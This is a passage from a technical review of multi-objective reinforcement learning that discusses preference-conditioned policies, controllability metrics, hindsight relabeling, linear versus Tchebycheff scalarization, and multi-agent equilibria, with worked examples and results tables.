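Random preferences could help by making a policy robust to unfamiliar behavior or by reproducing the priorities of real people. The evidence for robustness is much stronger. The Gigaflow policy beat the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks, although it used no human data and was not trained on the benchmarks themselves. On one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five of these to be avoidable and the policy's fault, and attributed most of the rest to the simulated traffic or to scenarios that began with a collision.

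It is unclear how much the random weights contributed to this, because Gigaflow also randomizes vehicle sizes and maps, adds noise and trains on 1.6 billion kilometers of driving. Its main results include no otherwise identical policy with fixed weights. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed the approach and confirmed that the weights produced the intended variety of driving, but their policies fell short of Gigaflow's on both benchmarks they used. They trace the gap to specific failures, such as exploiting the reward at traffic lights and lacking an incentive to stop at stop signs. Varying the weights does not fix such flaws in the reward terms themselves.

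Gigaflow's agents averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in a test where Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the noise and gave every agent weights that prioritize safety. This figure measures how safely a uniformly cautious population drives among its own copies, not how robust the policy is to varied drivers.

There is less evidence about drivers' real priorities. On a test of how well simulated agents reproduce recorded traffic, the Gigaflow policy scored 0.62 for realism, above several methods that had learned from human driving. This is surprisingly good for a policy trained without human data, but the test measures how agents move, not whether the range of weights used in training resembles the range of priorities among drivers. The designers did not derive those weights from human driving.

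Others doubt that self-play leads to human driving at all. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, argue that it can produce conventions that work well among the agents but are incompatible with people. Two populations with the same preferences can still have different conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. They consider random training conditions and careful reward design a brittle remedy, and instead use a minimal reward and keep the policy close to 30 minutes of recorded human driving. The resulting policies coordinate with human trajectories not in the training data. *SPACeR* (2025) has a similar aim and rewards agents for resembling a model of human driving.

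Calibrating to observed behavior could connect random weights to real people, but Vadori and colleagues used round figures as targets, not data from a named market. Even a good match would not prove that the distribution is right. In their first experiment, 23 parameters had to meet 11 targets, so many different distributions might have fitted equally well. The same behavior can also have different causes. A merchant may hold little stock because it dislikes the risk or because few customers sell to it. To tell which, a researcher would need to observe the same merchants under different conditions, or ask them.

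## Whether trained policies follow the preference they are given

All four views depend on the network responding to its preference weights. An operator who raises the weight on safety expects a safer team, and random weights make a population varied only if they lead to different behavior. Training encourages this response but does not guarantee it. A network may ignore the preference vector $\mathbf{w}$, respond to only some of its entries, or respond in the wrong direction. Controllability is how reliably a change in $\mathbf{w}$ produces the matching change in outcome. Few papers measure it, and the scores that papers usually report can hide a failure to respond correctly.

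### What the usual scores miss

In an example constructed for this reference, a network has learned three behaviors with return vectors (9, 2), (7, 7) and (2, 9). A user tries the weights (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). A network that followed the weights would produce the behaviors in that order, but this one produces them in reverse. The hypervolume (57, measured from the origin) and sparsity are the same for both orders, because they depend only on which behaviors are in the set. However, a user with weights (0.9, 0.1) gets a weighted return of 2.7 instead of 8.3.

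"Expected utility" names two different metrics, and only one of them detects the reversal. Felten and colleagues' formula takes the best solution in the set for each $\mathbf{w}$. Ambadkar and colleagues instead define expected utility as
$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}\big],$$
where $\mathbf{v}^{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}$ is the policy's return when given $\mathbf{w}$. The table compares the two, averaged over the three weight vectors. It also includes a network that ignores its weights and always returns (7, 7), and a fourth measure, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the policy's return.

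| Network | Hypervolume | Expected utility, best in set | Expected utility, delivered | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its weights | 57 | 7.87 | 7.87 | 1.00 |
| Reverses them | 57 | 7.87 | 4.13 | 0.55 |
| Ignores them | 49 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0.85 |

Delivered utility reveals the reversed network's failure but penalizes the network that ignores its weights fairly little. If that network's only solution were (8, 8), it would have a hypervolume of 64 and score 8 on both forms of expected utility, beating the network that follows its weights on all three measures. Users might even be happier with it. But a high score of this kind is evidence that the network behaves well on average, not that the preference weights control its behavior.

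Cosine similarity also fails to measure quality, because it compares only proportions. For the weights (0.9, 0.1), a return of (4.5, 0.5) has the maximum similarity of 1, although (9, 2) is better on both objectives.

Trained networks show similar disagreements between metrics. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for preference-conditioned policies, measures hypervolume, the share of a policy's solutions that are undominated, and an ordering score that checks whether returns rise with their weights. Pareto Set Learning had the highest hypervolume on most of the problems, but on three problems with five objectives, only 16%, 9% and 22% of its solutions were undominated. For most preferences on those three problems, a user could have done better by entering weights other than the ones they meant.

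### Measuring control directly

De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) use a more direct measure in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They run the policy with many weight vectors and, for each objective $k$, compute Spearman's rank correlation between the weight $w_k$ and the return $v_k$,
$$\rho_k = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(R(w_k), R(v_k)\big)}{\sigma_{R(w_k)}\,\sigma_{R(v_k)}},$$
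where $R$ replaces each number with its rank among the tested vectors. A score of 1 means the return always rises with the weight, and −1 means it always falls. In the example above, the first network scores 1 on both objectives and the second scores −1. The third has no score because its returns never vary.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, which trains on the sum of the rewards, with two versions of MOPPO, the multi-objective PPO of Terekhov and Gulcehre. One version receives $\mathbf{w}$ as an input and the other does not. Any useful measure of control should distinguish the version that receives $\mathbf{w}$ from the other two algorithms. The tasks were Tetris, a version of Snake in which many snakes compete for food, and a simplified online battle game (MOBA) in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They trained each algorithm 30 times on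 each task, selected the best runs and tested the conditioned policy with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors. They used the best-in-set form of expected utility.

| Task | Algorithm | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | PPO | 0.127 | 5.68 | 0.651 |
| | MOPPO without $\mathbf{w}$ | 0.118 | 5.71 | 0.646 |
| | MOPPO with $\mathbf{w}$ | 0.428 | 5.82 | 0.716 |
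| Snake | PPO | 1.168 | 1.99 | 0.783 |
| | MOPPO without $\mathbf{w}$ | 0.310 | 1.76 | 0.760 |
| | MOPPO with $\mathbf{w}$ | 1.021 | 1.97 | 0.783 |
| MOBA | PPO | 1.330 | 2.31 | 0.788 |
| | MOPPO without $\mathbf{w}$ | 0.345 | 1.65 | 0.764 |
| | MOPPO with $\mathbf{w}$ | 0.365 | 1.69 | 0.848 |

In Snake and MOBA, PPO has the highest hypervolume and expected utility, although users cannot steer it. In Snake, PPO's cosine similarity also equals that of the conditioned policy. Sparsity distinguishes the conditioned policy from the others, but only because its solutions are more spread out, which is normally considered a weakness.

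The rank correlations of the conditioned policy are much more informative.

| Task | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | clearing several lines: 0.87 | dropping pieces fast: 0.73 | rotating pieces: 0.70 |
| Snake | eating food: −0.16 | eating dead snakes: −0.66 | avoiding death: 0.96 |
| MOBA | avoiding death: 0.52 | gaining experience: 0.74 | destroying towers: 0.06 |

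In Tetris, the policy follows all three weights, even when they change during a game. After all the weight shifted to rotation halfway through an episode, the agent soon began to rotate pieces far more often. In Snake, only the weight on avoiding death works as intended. Raising the weight on eating dead snakes makes the policy eat them less, and the food weight has no clear effect.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the reward design in Snake. Eating a piece of a dead snake earns a reward of 0.01 and a collision brings a penalty of 1, so at equal weights, avoiding one collision is worth as much as eating a hundred pieces.

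The correlation between an objective's weight and its return can also be low or negative when the policy is optimal for the weights it is given. In an invented example, a network with three objectives can return (8, 0, 8) or (2, 9, 0). With weights (0.4, 0.6, 0), the second solution is better, and the return on the first objective is 2. With weights (0.3, 0, 0.7), the first solution is better, and that return is 8. The return on the first objective rose although its weight fell, because the solution that is best for the third objective is also best for the first. Survival and eating dead snakes may be related in the same way, since a snake that crashes early eats nothing more. A user who raised the weight to get more of that objective still might not get it.

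The study selected its runs by game performance and by return at equal weights, so it shows little about how much control varies between training runs.

### Training on too few preferences

One cause of poor control is a form of relabeling meant to improve it. The relabeling described earlier draws new preference vectors at random, but this form uses the trade-off that the agent achieved. If an episode returned 3 on speed and 1 on safety, the algorithm stores it as if the user had asked for (0.75, 0.25). The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, which relabels goals instead of preferences.

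The analogy is limited because any place an agent has reached is a valid goal, but the trade-off it achieved may differ from the one it would achieve if it tried to serve the corresponding weights. For example, a one-legged robot that falls over after a few steps has some ratio of speed to energy use, but that ratio has little to do with the trade-off anyone would want.

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) tested this substitution with four algorithms in nine simulated environments, mostly walking and running robots. The researchers first corrected an error in the standard formula, which sets negative returns to zero before it calculates the new weights. The return for energy use is always negative, so the relabeled preference could never give it any weight. On one four-legged robot, correcting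 the formula removed the apparent harm from relabeling.

Even with the corrected formula, relabeling lowered expected utility in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and environment. It raised expected utility in only one and had no clear effect in the other 16. In the worst case, expected utility fell by four times the standard deviation between runs.

Bonin and colleagues call the cause "preference coverage collapse". The critic receives $\mathbf{w}$ as an input, so it learns accurate values only for preferences that appear in its training data. If every stored episode carries the trade-off that the agent happened to achieve, those preferences cluster in one region, and the critic has to guess elsewhere. Several results support this account:

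- The relabeled data were not especially noisy. The critic's prediction errors on them were smaller than on the original data in 34 of 36 combinations, so the critic fitted the narrow region well.
- Where relabeling did harm, the policy fell more than 10% short of the baseline's utility for 69% of preferences on average. Bonin and colleagues call this share the abandoned preference mass.
- On a hopping robot with two objectives, relabeling half of the data did no harm. Relabeling three quarters of it lowered performance by 0.49 standard deviations, and relabeling all of it by 3.48. A minority of original preferences was enough to maintain most of the coverage.

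The remedy blends the requested and the achieved preference:
$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{used}} = 0.75\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{requested}} + 0.25\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{achieved}}.$$
If the user asks for (0.2, 0.8) and the agent achieves (0.9, 0.1), the critic trains on (0.375, 0.625). When the same blend was used for every combination, 16 of the 19 harmed combinations returned to their baseline, and the abandoned share fell from 69% to 6%. One combination that relabeling had not affected got worse.

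These experiments do not measure whether the policy responds to a change in preference in the right direction. Bonin and colleagues calculate the abandoned share from the set of returns the policy can produce, so a network that matched the right solutions to the preferences in reverse order would get the same score. Their formula for expected utility uses the return delivered for each preference, but they also describe the metric as calculated from that set, so it is unclear which version produced their figures.

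With several agents, the achieved trade-off is an even less reliable label because it also depends on what the other agents do. At the crossing, a car with progress weight 0.9 always goes, but relabeling would assign it a different preference depending on which car it meets. If it meets a car like itself, it gets (2, 0), which would be relabeled as a preference of (1, 0). If it meets a cautious car, it gets (4, 3), which would be relabeled as about (0.57, 0.43).

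### Conflicting objectives and collapsed policies

A network can also fail to respond to the preference after training on the full range of preferences. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to gradient interference and to representational collapse, in which the network settles on one safe behavior for every $\mathbf{w}$. Their method, D3PO, reduces the interference by weighting the objectives late. It targets the collapse with an extra loss term that compares the policy's behavior under $\mathbf{w}$ with its behavior under a slightly different vector $\mathbf{w}'$:
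$$L_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{w})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{w}')) - \alpha\|\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}'\|_1\big)^2\Big].$$
Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. The target for this difference is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. For the vectors (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) with $\alpha = 1$, the target is 0.2, so a policy that behaves identically under both has a penalty of 0.04.

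The term sets the size of the difference in behavior but not its direction. A policy that responded to its preference weights in reverse could satisfy the term perfectly, so the direction has to come from the weighted PPO losses.

Ambadkar and colleagues tested the two components by removing each in turn and training for 1.5 million steps. The table gives hypervolumes in units of $10^5$, with standard deviations.

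| Version | Humanoid | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full D3PO | 3.76 ± 0.11 | 1.30 ± 0.03 | 1.91 ± 0.18 |
| Without late weighting | 1.50 ± 0.17 | 1.23 ± 0.03 | 1.53 ± 0.11 |
| Without the diversity term | 2.32 ± 0.05 | 1.22 ± 0.06 | 1.86 ± 0.07 |

Both components matter a great deal on the humanoid, though varying the diversity term's coefficient from 0.01 to 1 barely changed the hypervolume there. On Ant, the effect of removing the diversity term was well within the variation between runs.

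The version without late weighting kept the diversity term, but its front on the humanoid still shrank to a single point, so the diversity term alone cannot prevent this kind of collapse. A network may behave differently under each $\mathbf{w}$ and still produce a one-point front if one of its outcomes dominates all the others, so such a front does not prove that the network ignores its weights.

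Ambadkar and colleagues also cite a sparsity of 0.00 for several competing methods on the humanoid as a sign of total collapse. But sparsity in that table is in units of 10,000, and D3PO's own value of 0.003 would round to 0.00 at two decimal places. Their plots are better evidence, since they show that some competitors found only one or two undominated solutions.

An earlier method, from *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), explicitly aims for control. It trains one policy that takes the user's preference and should produce behavior in the matching region of the Pareto front. According to Ambadkar and colleagues, the method computes a separate gradient for each objective and then adjusts the combined update to reduce conflicts, which requires solving a small optimization problem at every step. Yang,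 Zhou and colleagues also developed a preference-aware optimizer, analyzed its convergence and controllability mathematically, and report significantly better controllability than existing methods in environments with up to six objectives.

That claim depends on how they measured control. De las Heras Molins and colleagues state that the 2025 paper used cosine similarity, combined across all objectives. A combined score could hide one objective that does not respond, and the network in the example that ignored its weights still scored 0.85. In the tests of Ambadkar and colleagues, D3PO reached a hypervolume of 403,000 on the humanoid, about twice the method's 198,000, but hypervolume does not measure control. No published comparison appears to have scored both methods by rank correlation.

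### Teams and mixed populations

The standard multi-agent benchmarks do not fill this gap. MOMAland has more than ten environments, which differ in the number of agents, the form of the observations and whether rewards are shared. It also provides baseline algorithms and tools that simplify a task by scalarizing the rewards or putting one central agent in charge. In one environment, drones gather around a target while keeping away from each other, so a user can see the trade-off in how tight the formation is. This would make it a good place to test whether policies follow the preference they are given, but the usual scores for shared rewards, hypervolume and best-in-set expected utility, measure only the quality of the set of outcomes.

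MOSMAC is a set of multi-objective StarCraft tasks in which a team fights enemy units and also has to reach a strategic position. Its reward is
$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{combat}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{position}},$$
where $\alpha$ is the weight on combat. The developers tested nine standard multi-agent algorithms, which struggled when a task required a long sequence of objectives. These algorithms learn from a single reward number and have no separate input for preferences, so the results measure how well a team learns a given trade-off but don't show whether a trained team can switch to another.

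The Snake and MOBA results are the closest to a controllability measurement with several agents. But all agents in a test episode shared one weight vector, so the scores measure how the whole population responds when everyone's preferences change together, which can differ from how an agent responds to its own weights. At the crossing, if both cars have a progress weight of 0.7 and randomize as in the symmetric equilibrium, each makes 2.08 units of progress on average. If both weights rise to 0.9, both cars always go and each makes 2. The correlation between weight and progress would be negative over this range, even though both cars follow their weights perfectly.

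*CounterPlay* changes only one car's weights in its replays, but it does not measure how reliably each objective responds. No published study appears to measure controllability for the team methods MO-MIX, MOVDN and MOMA-AC, or for one agent's $\mathbf{w}$ when the other agents' weights also vary.

The crossing example shows why the other agents' weights have to vary in such a test. Suppose car 1's progress weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If car 2's progress weight is 0.1, car 1's (progress, safety) return changes from (0, 4) to (4, 3), so it gains 4 units of progress and loses 1 of safety. If car 2's weight is 0.9, car 1's return changes from (1, 4) to (2, 0), so it gains 1 unit of progress and loses 4 of safety. Car 1 makes more progress in both cases, as it should, but a user who had tested it only in cautious traffic would not expect such a large loss of safety for so little progress.

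An experiment to settle the question could use a trained policy that accepts a separate preference vector for each agent, such as a driving policy trained with random weights:

1. Freeze the policy and draw 50 sets of weights for the other agents. Include some sets in which nearly everyone has similar preferences.
2. For each set, run one agent with 21 different values of $\mathbf{w}$, from the same starting positions.
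3. Calculate the rank correlation for each objective separately within each of the 50 sets, and report the worst results as well as the average. Also record how the other agents' returns change.
4. For a few combinations, train a new policy for that agent with $\mathbf{w}$ fixed and the others frozen, and compare the weighted returns. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for a single humanoid robot.

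The first three steps require 1,050 test conditions but no training. The fourth would show whether a correlation is weak because of a flaw in the policy or because even the best available response to the other agents would produce a weak one. If the other agents can see the changed weights, as in the global-preference method, the researcher should run the test twice, once showing them the new weights and once the old ones. The difference between the two runs is the part of the effect that comes from their reactions to the new weights.

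For a team with one shared $\mathbf{w}$, only the second step is needed, with the change applied to all agents at once and scored on the team's return vector. Hu and colleagues already ran MO-MIX with 81 weight vectors in the particle world, so their records might be enough to calculate its rank correlations. To test MIRL-D, the dynamic method of Xia and Herrmann, a researcher could replace the controller's output with chosen weights. The actor might respond poorly to weights that the controller rarely produced, which would show how narrow a range of preferences the actor had learned.

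## Whether a weighted sum can express a preference

Even a policy that performs optimally for every preference vector produces only outcomes that maximize some weighted sum of the objectives. Some researchers consider linear weights sufficient because randomly mixing policies can supply the trade-offs that the weights miss. Others want general utility functions because people may care about balance between objectives or minimum levels of each, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

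Suppose an operator can choose among three policies with the return vectors A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4). None of them dominates another. If the first objective has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, A is worth $10w$, B is worth $10(1-w)$ and C is worth 4. The better of A and B is always worth at least 5, so no weights select C. C lies below the straight line from A to B, and researchers call a front with such a dent non-convex. The ride-hailing platform that looks up recorded outcomes would never find C in its table, however many weight vectors it tested.

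### Judging averages or single outcomes

The operator could flip a coin between A and B before each run. The average return is then (5, 5), which is better than C on both objectives. Whether the operator should prefer the coin flip to C depends on what it cares about. Suppose the operator's utility is the smaller of the two entries.

| | Utility of the average return | Average utility of the runs |
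|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between A and B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If the operator judges averages, it prefers the coin flip. If it judges each run, it prefers C, because every run of the coin flip leaves one objective at zero. The two columns correspond to two criteria. With $\mathbf{R}$ as the return vector of one run and $u$ as the utility function, they are
$$\text{scalarized expected returns (SER)} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]\big), \qquad \text{expected scalarized returns (ESR)} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R})\big].$$

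For a weighted sum, the expected utility of the returns always equals the utility of the expected returns, so a user with linear preferences never has to choose between the two. With other utility functions, they can differ greatly. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a policy that averages 50% more than another policy on both objectives but has zero utility in every episode.

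Medical treatment calls for ESR, according to *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), because each patient cares about their own cure and side effects, not the average over all patients. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a daily commuter who wants both speed and comfort. The commuter may care about the average over many trips, in which case SER applies.

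Lin objects that ESR can select a policy whose average return is dominated by another policy's. The published example has the same structure as the one above, with options (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the utility $\sqrt{v_1}+\sqrt{v_2}$. ESR selects the first option, although choosing between the other two with equal probability gives a better average of (0.5, 0.5). This is a flaw only if averages matter. A patient who gets one treatment has no reason to give up a tolerable result for a better average they will not experience.

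ESR is also harder to learn. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a non-linear utility does not distribute over the sum of immediate and future rewards, so the Bellman equation behind Q-learning no longer holds. Suppose an agent with the smaller-entry utility has already collected (3, 0) and can still earn either (0, 3) or (2, 2). It should choose (0, 3), because that brings its total to (3, 3), with utility 3, while (2, 2) brings it to (5, 2), with utility 2. If it compared only the future rewards, it would choose (2, 2), which has utility 2 against 0 for (0, 3). The agent therefore has to take into account what it has already collected, which it could ignore if the utility were linear.

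Value decomposition has a similar problem in teams. If two agents contribute (3, 0) and (0, 3), the team's utility is 3, but each contribution alone has a utility of 0. Adding the agents' utilities therefore gives 0 instead of 3, whereas with a weighted sum it gives the team's utility for every $\mathbf{w}$. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) addresses ESR in teams and notes that finding a set of optimal policies under this criterion requires a distribution over returns, not only their mean.

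### How random mixing fills the gaps

The defense of linear weights applies to users who judge a policy by its average returns. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that if a single agent may randomize its actions, the average returns it can achieve form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal return therefore has the highest weighted sum for some weights. This contradicts the belief that these sets have irregular shapes, which they trace back more than a decade.

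This is because an average return depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its average return vector is
$$\mathbf{J} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\mathbf{r}(s,a).$$
With finitely many states and actions, the possible values of $\mu$ satisfy finitely many linear constraints, so they form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Since $\mathbf{J}$ is linear in $\mu$, the achievable returns also form a convex polytope. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that deterministic policies are enough to reach all its corners.

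However, the weights cannot specify a point between two corners. At weights (0.5, 0.5), A, B and every mixture of them are worth 5. At (0.51, 0.49), only A is optimal. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to a corner, and that the few exceptions leave a face of solutions tied, so an algorithm given those weights could return any solution on that face. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that linear weights give less control over randomized policies, even though they cover the front. For deterministic policies, they give an example in which linear weights miss part of the front, as they miss C here.

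An operator who wants (7, 3) can get it by running A in 70% of episodes and B in the rest. But the 70% then expresses the preference, and the operator has to choose it separately from $\mathbf{w}$. The operator can also mix within an episode. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a point on an edge between two neighboring corners requires randomizing in at most one state, while the best point for a non-linear utility may lie inside a face and require randomizing in up to $K$ states.

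CAPQL, Lu and colleagues' algorithm, makes the policy change smoothly with the weights. It does this by adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward. One such function is entropy, which is higher when the agent acts more randomly. In the example, suppose the agent can choose only A or B and receives an entropy bonus with coefficient 1. It then chooses A 50% of the time at weights (0.5, 0.5) and 88% of the time at (0.6, 0.4).

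The bonus also rewards randomness that has no benefit. If C is added as a third action, the agent chooses it about 16% of the time at equal weights, and the average return falls from (5, 5) to (4.84, 4.84). A smaller coefficient reduces this loss but makes the agent's behavior change more abruptly as the weights change.

### Why separate agents need a shared signal

The convexity result assumes a single decision-maker. Suppose instead that two agents each choose an action at the same time without communicating. The team gets A if both choose $a$, B if both choose $b$, and C if both choose $c$. If their actions differ, it gets (0, 0).

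If each agent flips its own coin to choose between $a$ and $b$, they match only half the time. The average return is (2.5, 2.5), which is worse than C on both objectives. No other independent randomization beats C either. C is therefore on the Pareto front even for an operator who judges by average return, but linear weights still never select it.

With a shared random signal, the team can average (5, 5) again. If both agents see the same coin flip, they can both choose $a$ on heads and $b$ on tails. The signal need not carry information about the environment, so the agents could store an identical list of random numbers before they separate. But they must also learn to use the signal. MO-MIX's agents, for example, would need it as an additional input.

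Research on decentralized control reaches the same conclusion for teams with constraints. Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, cite earlier results showing that such teams generally need joint randomization for strong duality, which lets a weighted penalty replace a constraint without loss. They also prove that having each agent independently draw one of several policies gives the team no advantage over randomizing individual actions.

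In the example, suppose the operator wants to maximize the first objective while the second averages at least 5. With a shared coin, the team gets (5, 5). Without one, its best result is (0.86, 5), which it gets when each agent chooses $b$ about 71% of the time and $a$ otherwise.

Ordinary team learning can ignore this issue because it has only one objective. According to *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* (2019), the policies available with shared randomness form a convex set whose extreme points are deterministic, so a team that minimizes a single cost gains nothing from randomizing. The same is true of a team that maximizes one weighted sum. Shared randomness becomes useful when the operator wants a balance between objectives that lies between those extreme points.

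### Tchebycheff scalarization

An alternative is to keep the preference vector but change the rule that uses it. Tchebycheff scalarization measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and selects the return vector $\mathbf{v}$ whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:
$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\ \max_{k}\ w_k\,(z_k - v_k).$$

With the ideal point (10, 10) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A and B and 3 for C. If the operator can choose only among these three, the rule selects C, as it does for any first weight between 0.375 and 0.625. If mixing is allowed, the rule with equal weights selects (5, 5), where the largest weighted shortfall is 2.5. Qiu and colleagues favor this rule because it can reach the whole front, with or without randomization, and the weights control which point it selects.

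The rule can give an improved outcome the same score as the original. At equal weights, (5, 5) and (5, 8) score the same because they have the same largest shortfall. The rule also has kinks where the largest shortfall switches from one objective to another, which makes gradient-based training harder. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) introduced a version without kinks. Written as a utility to maximize, it is
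$$u(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{w}) = -\tau\log\sum_{k}\exp\!\left(\frac{w_k(z_k-v_k)}{\tau}\right),$$
where $\tau>0$ controls the smoothing. At $\tau = 1$, improving from (5, 5) to (5, 8) raises the utility from −3.19 to −2.70.

*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the smooth version approaches the original rule as $\tau$ goes to zero and the weighted sum as $\tau$ grows. The table shows what each rule selects for a single agent that can mix A and B.

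| First weight | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff | Smooth, $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | any mixture | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| 0.51 | (10, 0) | (5.1, 4.9) | (5.14, 4.86) |
| 0.70 | (10, 0) | (7, 3) | (7.85, 2.15) |
| 0.90 | (10, 0) | (9, 1) | (10, 0) |

These weights no longer express an exchange rate between objectives, and their effect depends on the ideal point. At weights (0.7, 0.3), the original rule selects (7, 3) if the ideal point is (10, 10), but (10, 0) if it is (20, 20). A user who sets the weights therefore also needs to know the ideal point, which deep-learning systems usually have to estimate from data.

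### A unique return for each preference

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove that the smooth rule removes both the ties and the jumps of linear weights. They assume a single agent, finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards, and an ideal point at least as high as any achievable return on each objective. The user judges averages, as under SER. They prove three things:

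- For every $\mathbf{w}$ with only positive weights, exactly one return vector is optimal, and it is Pareto-optimal. Several policies may produce it.
- Every Pareto-optimal return vector is optimal for some positive weights.
- If all weights stay above a fixed minimum, the optimal return is Lipschitz-continuous in $\mathbf{w}$, meaning that it moves at most a constant times as far as the weights do.

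The first result depends on the shape of $u$. If two different returns tied for best, every mixture of them would also be achievable. Because $u$ is curved, a mixture would score higher than both, unless one return was better than the other on every objective, in which case they could not have tied.

Kubo and colleagues also give an algorithm, Concave Mirror Descent Policy Iteration (CMDPI), that finds this return by solving a series of ordinary single-objective problems:

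1. Calculate the average return vector $\mathbf{J}$ of the current policy $\pi_k$.
2. Calculate the gradient $\mathbf{g}_k$ of $u$ at $\mathbf{J}$. Its entries are positive and act as temporary weights, which are larger for objectives with large weighted shortfalls.
3. Use $\mathbf{g}_k\cdot\mathbf{r}$ as the reward, and compute action values $Q_{k+1}$ for a problem that also penalizes moving away from $\pi_k$.
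4. Update the policy by
$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_{k+1}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right),$$
where a larger $\alpha$ makes the step smaller, and repeat.

In the example with weights (0.7, 0.3), $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$, an agent that starts by choosing A half the time gets temporary weights of about (0.62, 0.04). These strongly favor A, and the update raises its probability to 0.64. The first objective's shortfall is now smaller, so its temporary weight drops. The probability of A then rises to 0.72 and 0.75, and approaches the optimum of 0.785. Each step is a linear problem, but the algorithm recalculates the weights before the policy reaches a corner.

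Kubo and colleagues prove that the remaining gap in utility after $k$ steps is at most a constant divided by $k$. They also show that the policy changes continuously with $\mathbf{w}$ after any finite number of steps, if the starting policy does so and gives every action a positive probability. These guarantees apply to exact calculations with a table of values, and the paper has no theory for neural networks.

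Kubo and colleagues also built deep-learning versions. On eight tasks with discrete actions, CMDPI had the best average rank for hypervolume among six methods, at 1.75, followed by their own simpler variant at 3.00. For expected utility, CMDPI's average rank of 3.12 was slightly better than PreCo's 3.38, but the gap was smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.5. In continuous control, they tested only the simpler variant because the full update is harder to implement stably there. None of these scores measures whether the return changes smoothly with the weights, as the theory predicts.

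The theory does not apply to teams whose members randomize independently, because their set of achievable returns need not be convex. In the game with actions $a$, $b$ and $c$, the original Tchebycheff rule selects C, at (4, 4), when the first weight is just below 0.59. Just above 0.59, each agent should choose $a$ about 63% of the time and $b$ otherwise, for an average return of about (4, 1.35). A tiny change in the weights thus reduces the team's return on the second objective by about two thirds, and light smoothing does not remove the jump. If the agents randomize using a shared signal, the set of achievable returns is convex again.

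### Games without an equilibrium

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium under linear weights or under ESR, because each outcome is then worth a single number to each agent. Under SER, a game may have no Nash equilibrium when each agent has its own non-linear utility function. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* shows this with the "(Im)balancing act", a game in which two players each choose left, middle or right and both receive the same vector.

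| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Middle | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Left** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Player 1: Middle** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Player 1: Right** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Player 1's utility is $v_1^2+v_2^2$, which is higher when the entries are further apart, and player 2's is $v_1v_2$, which is higher when they are closer together. The entries always sum to 4, so player 1's utility equals 16 minus twice player 2's, and their interests are directly opposed.

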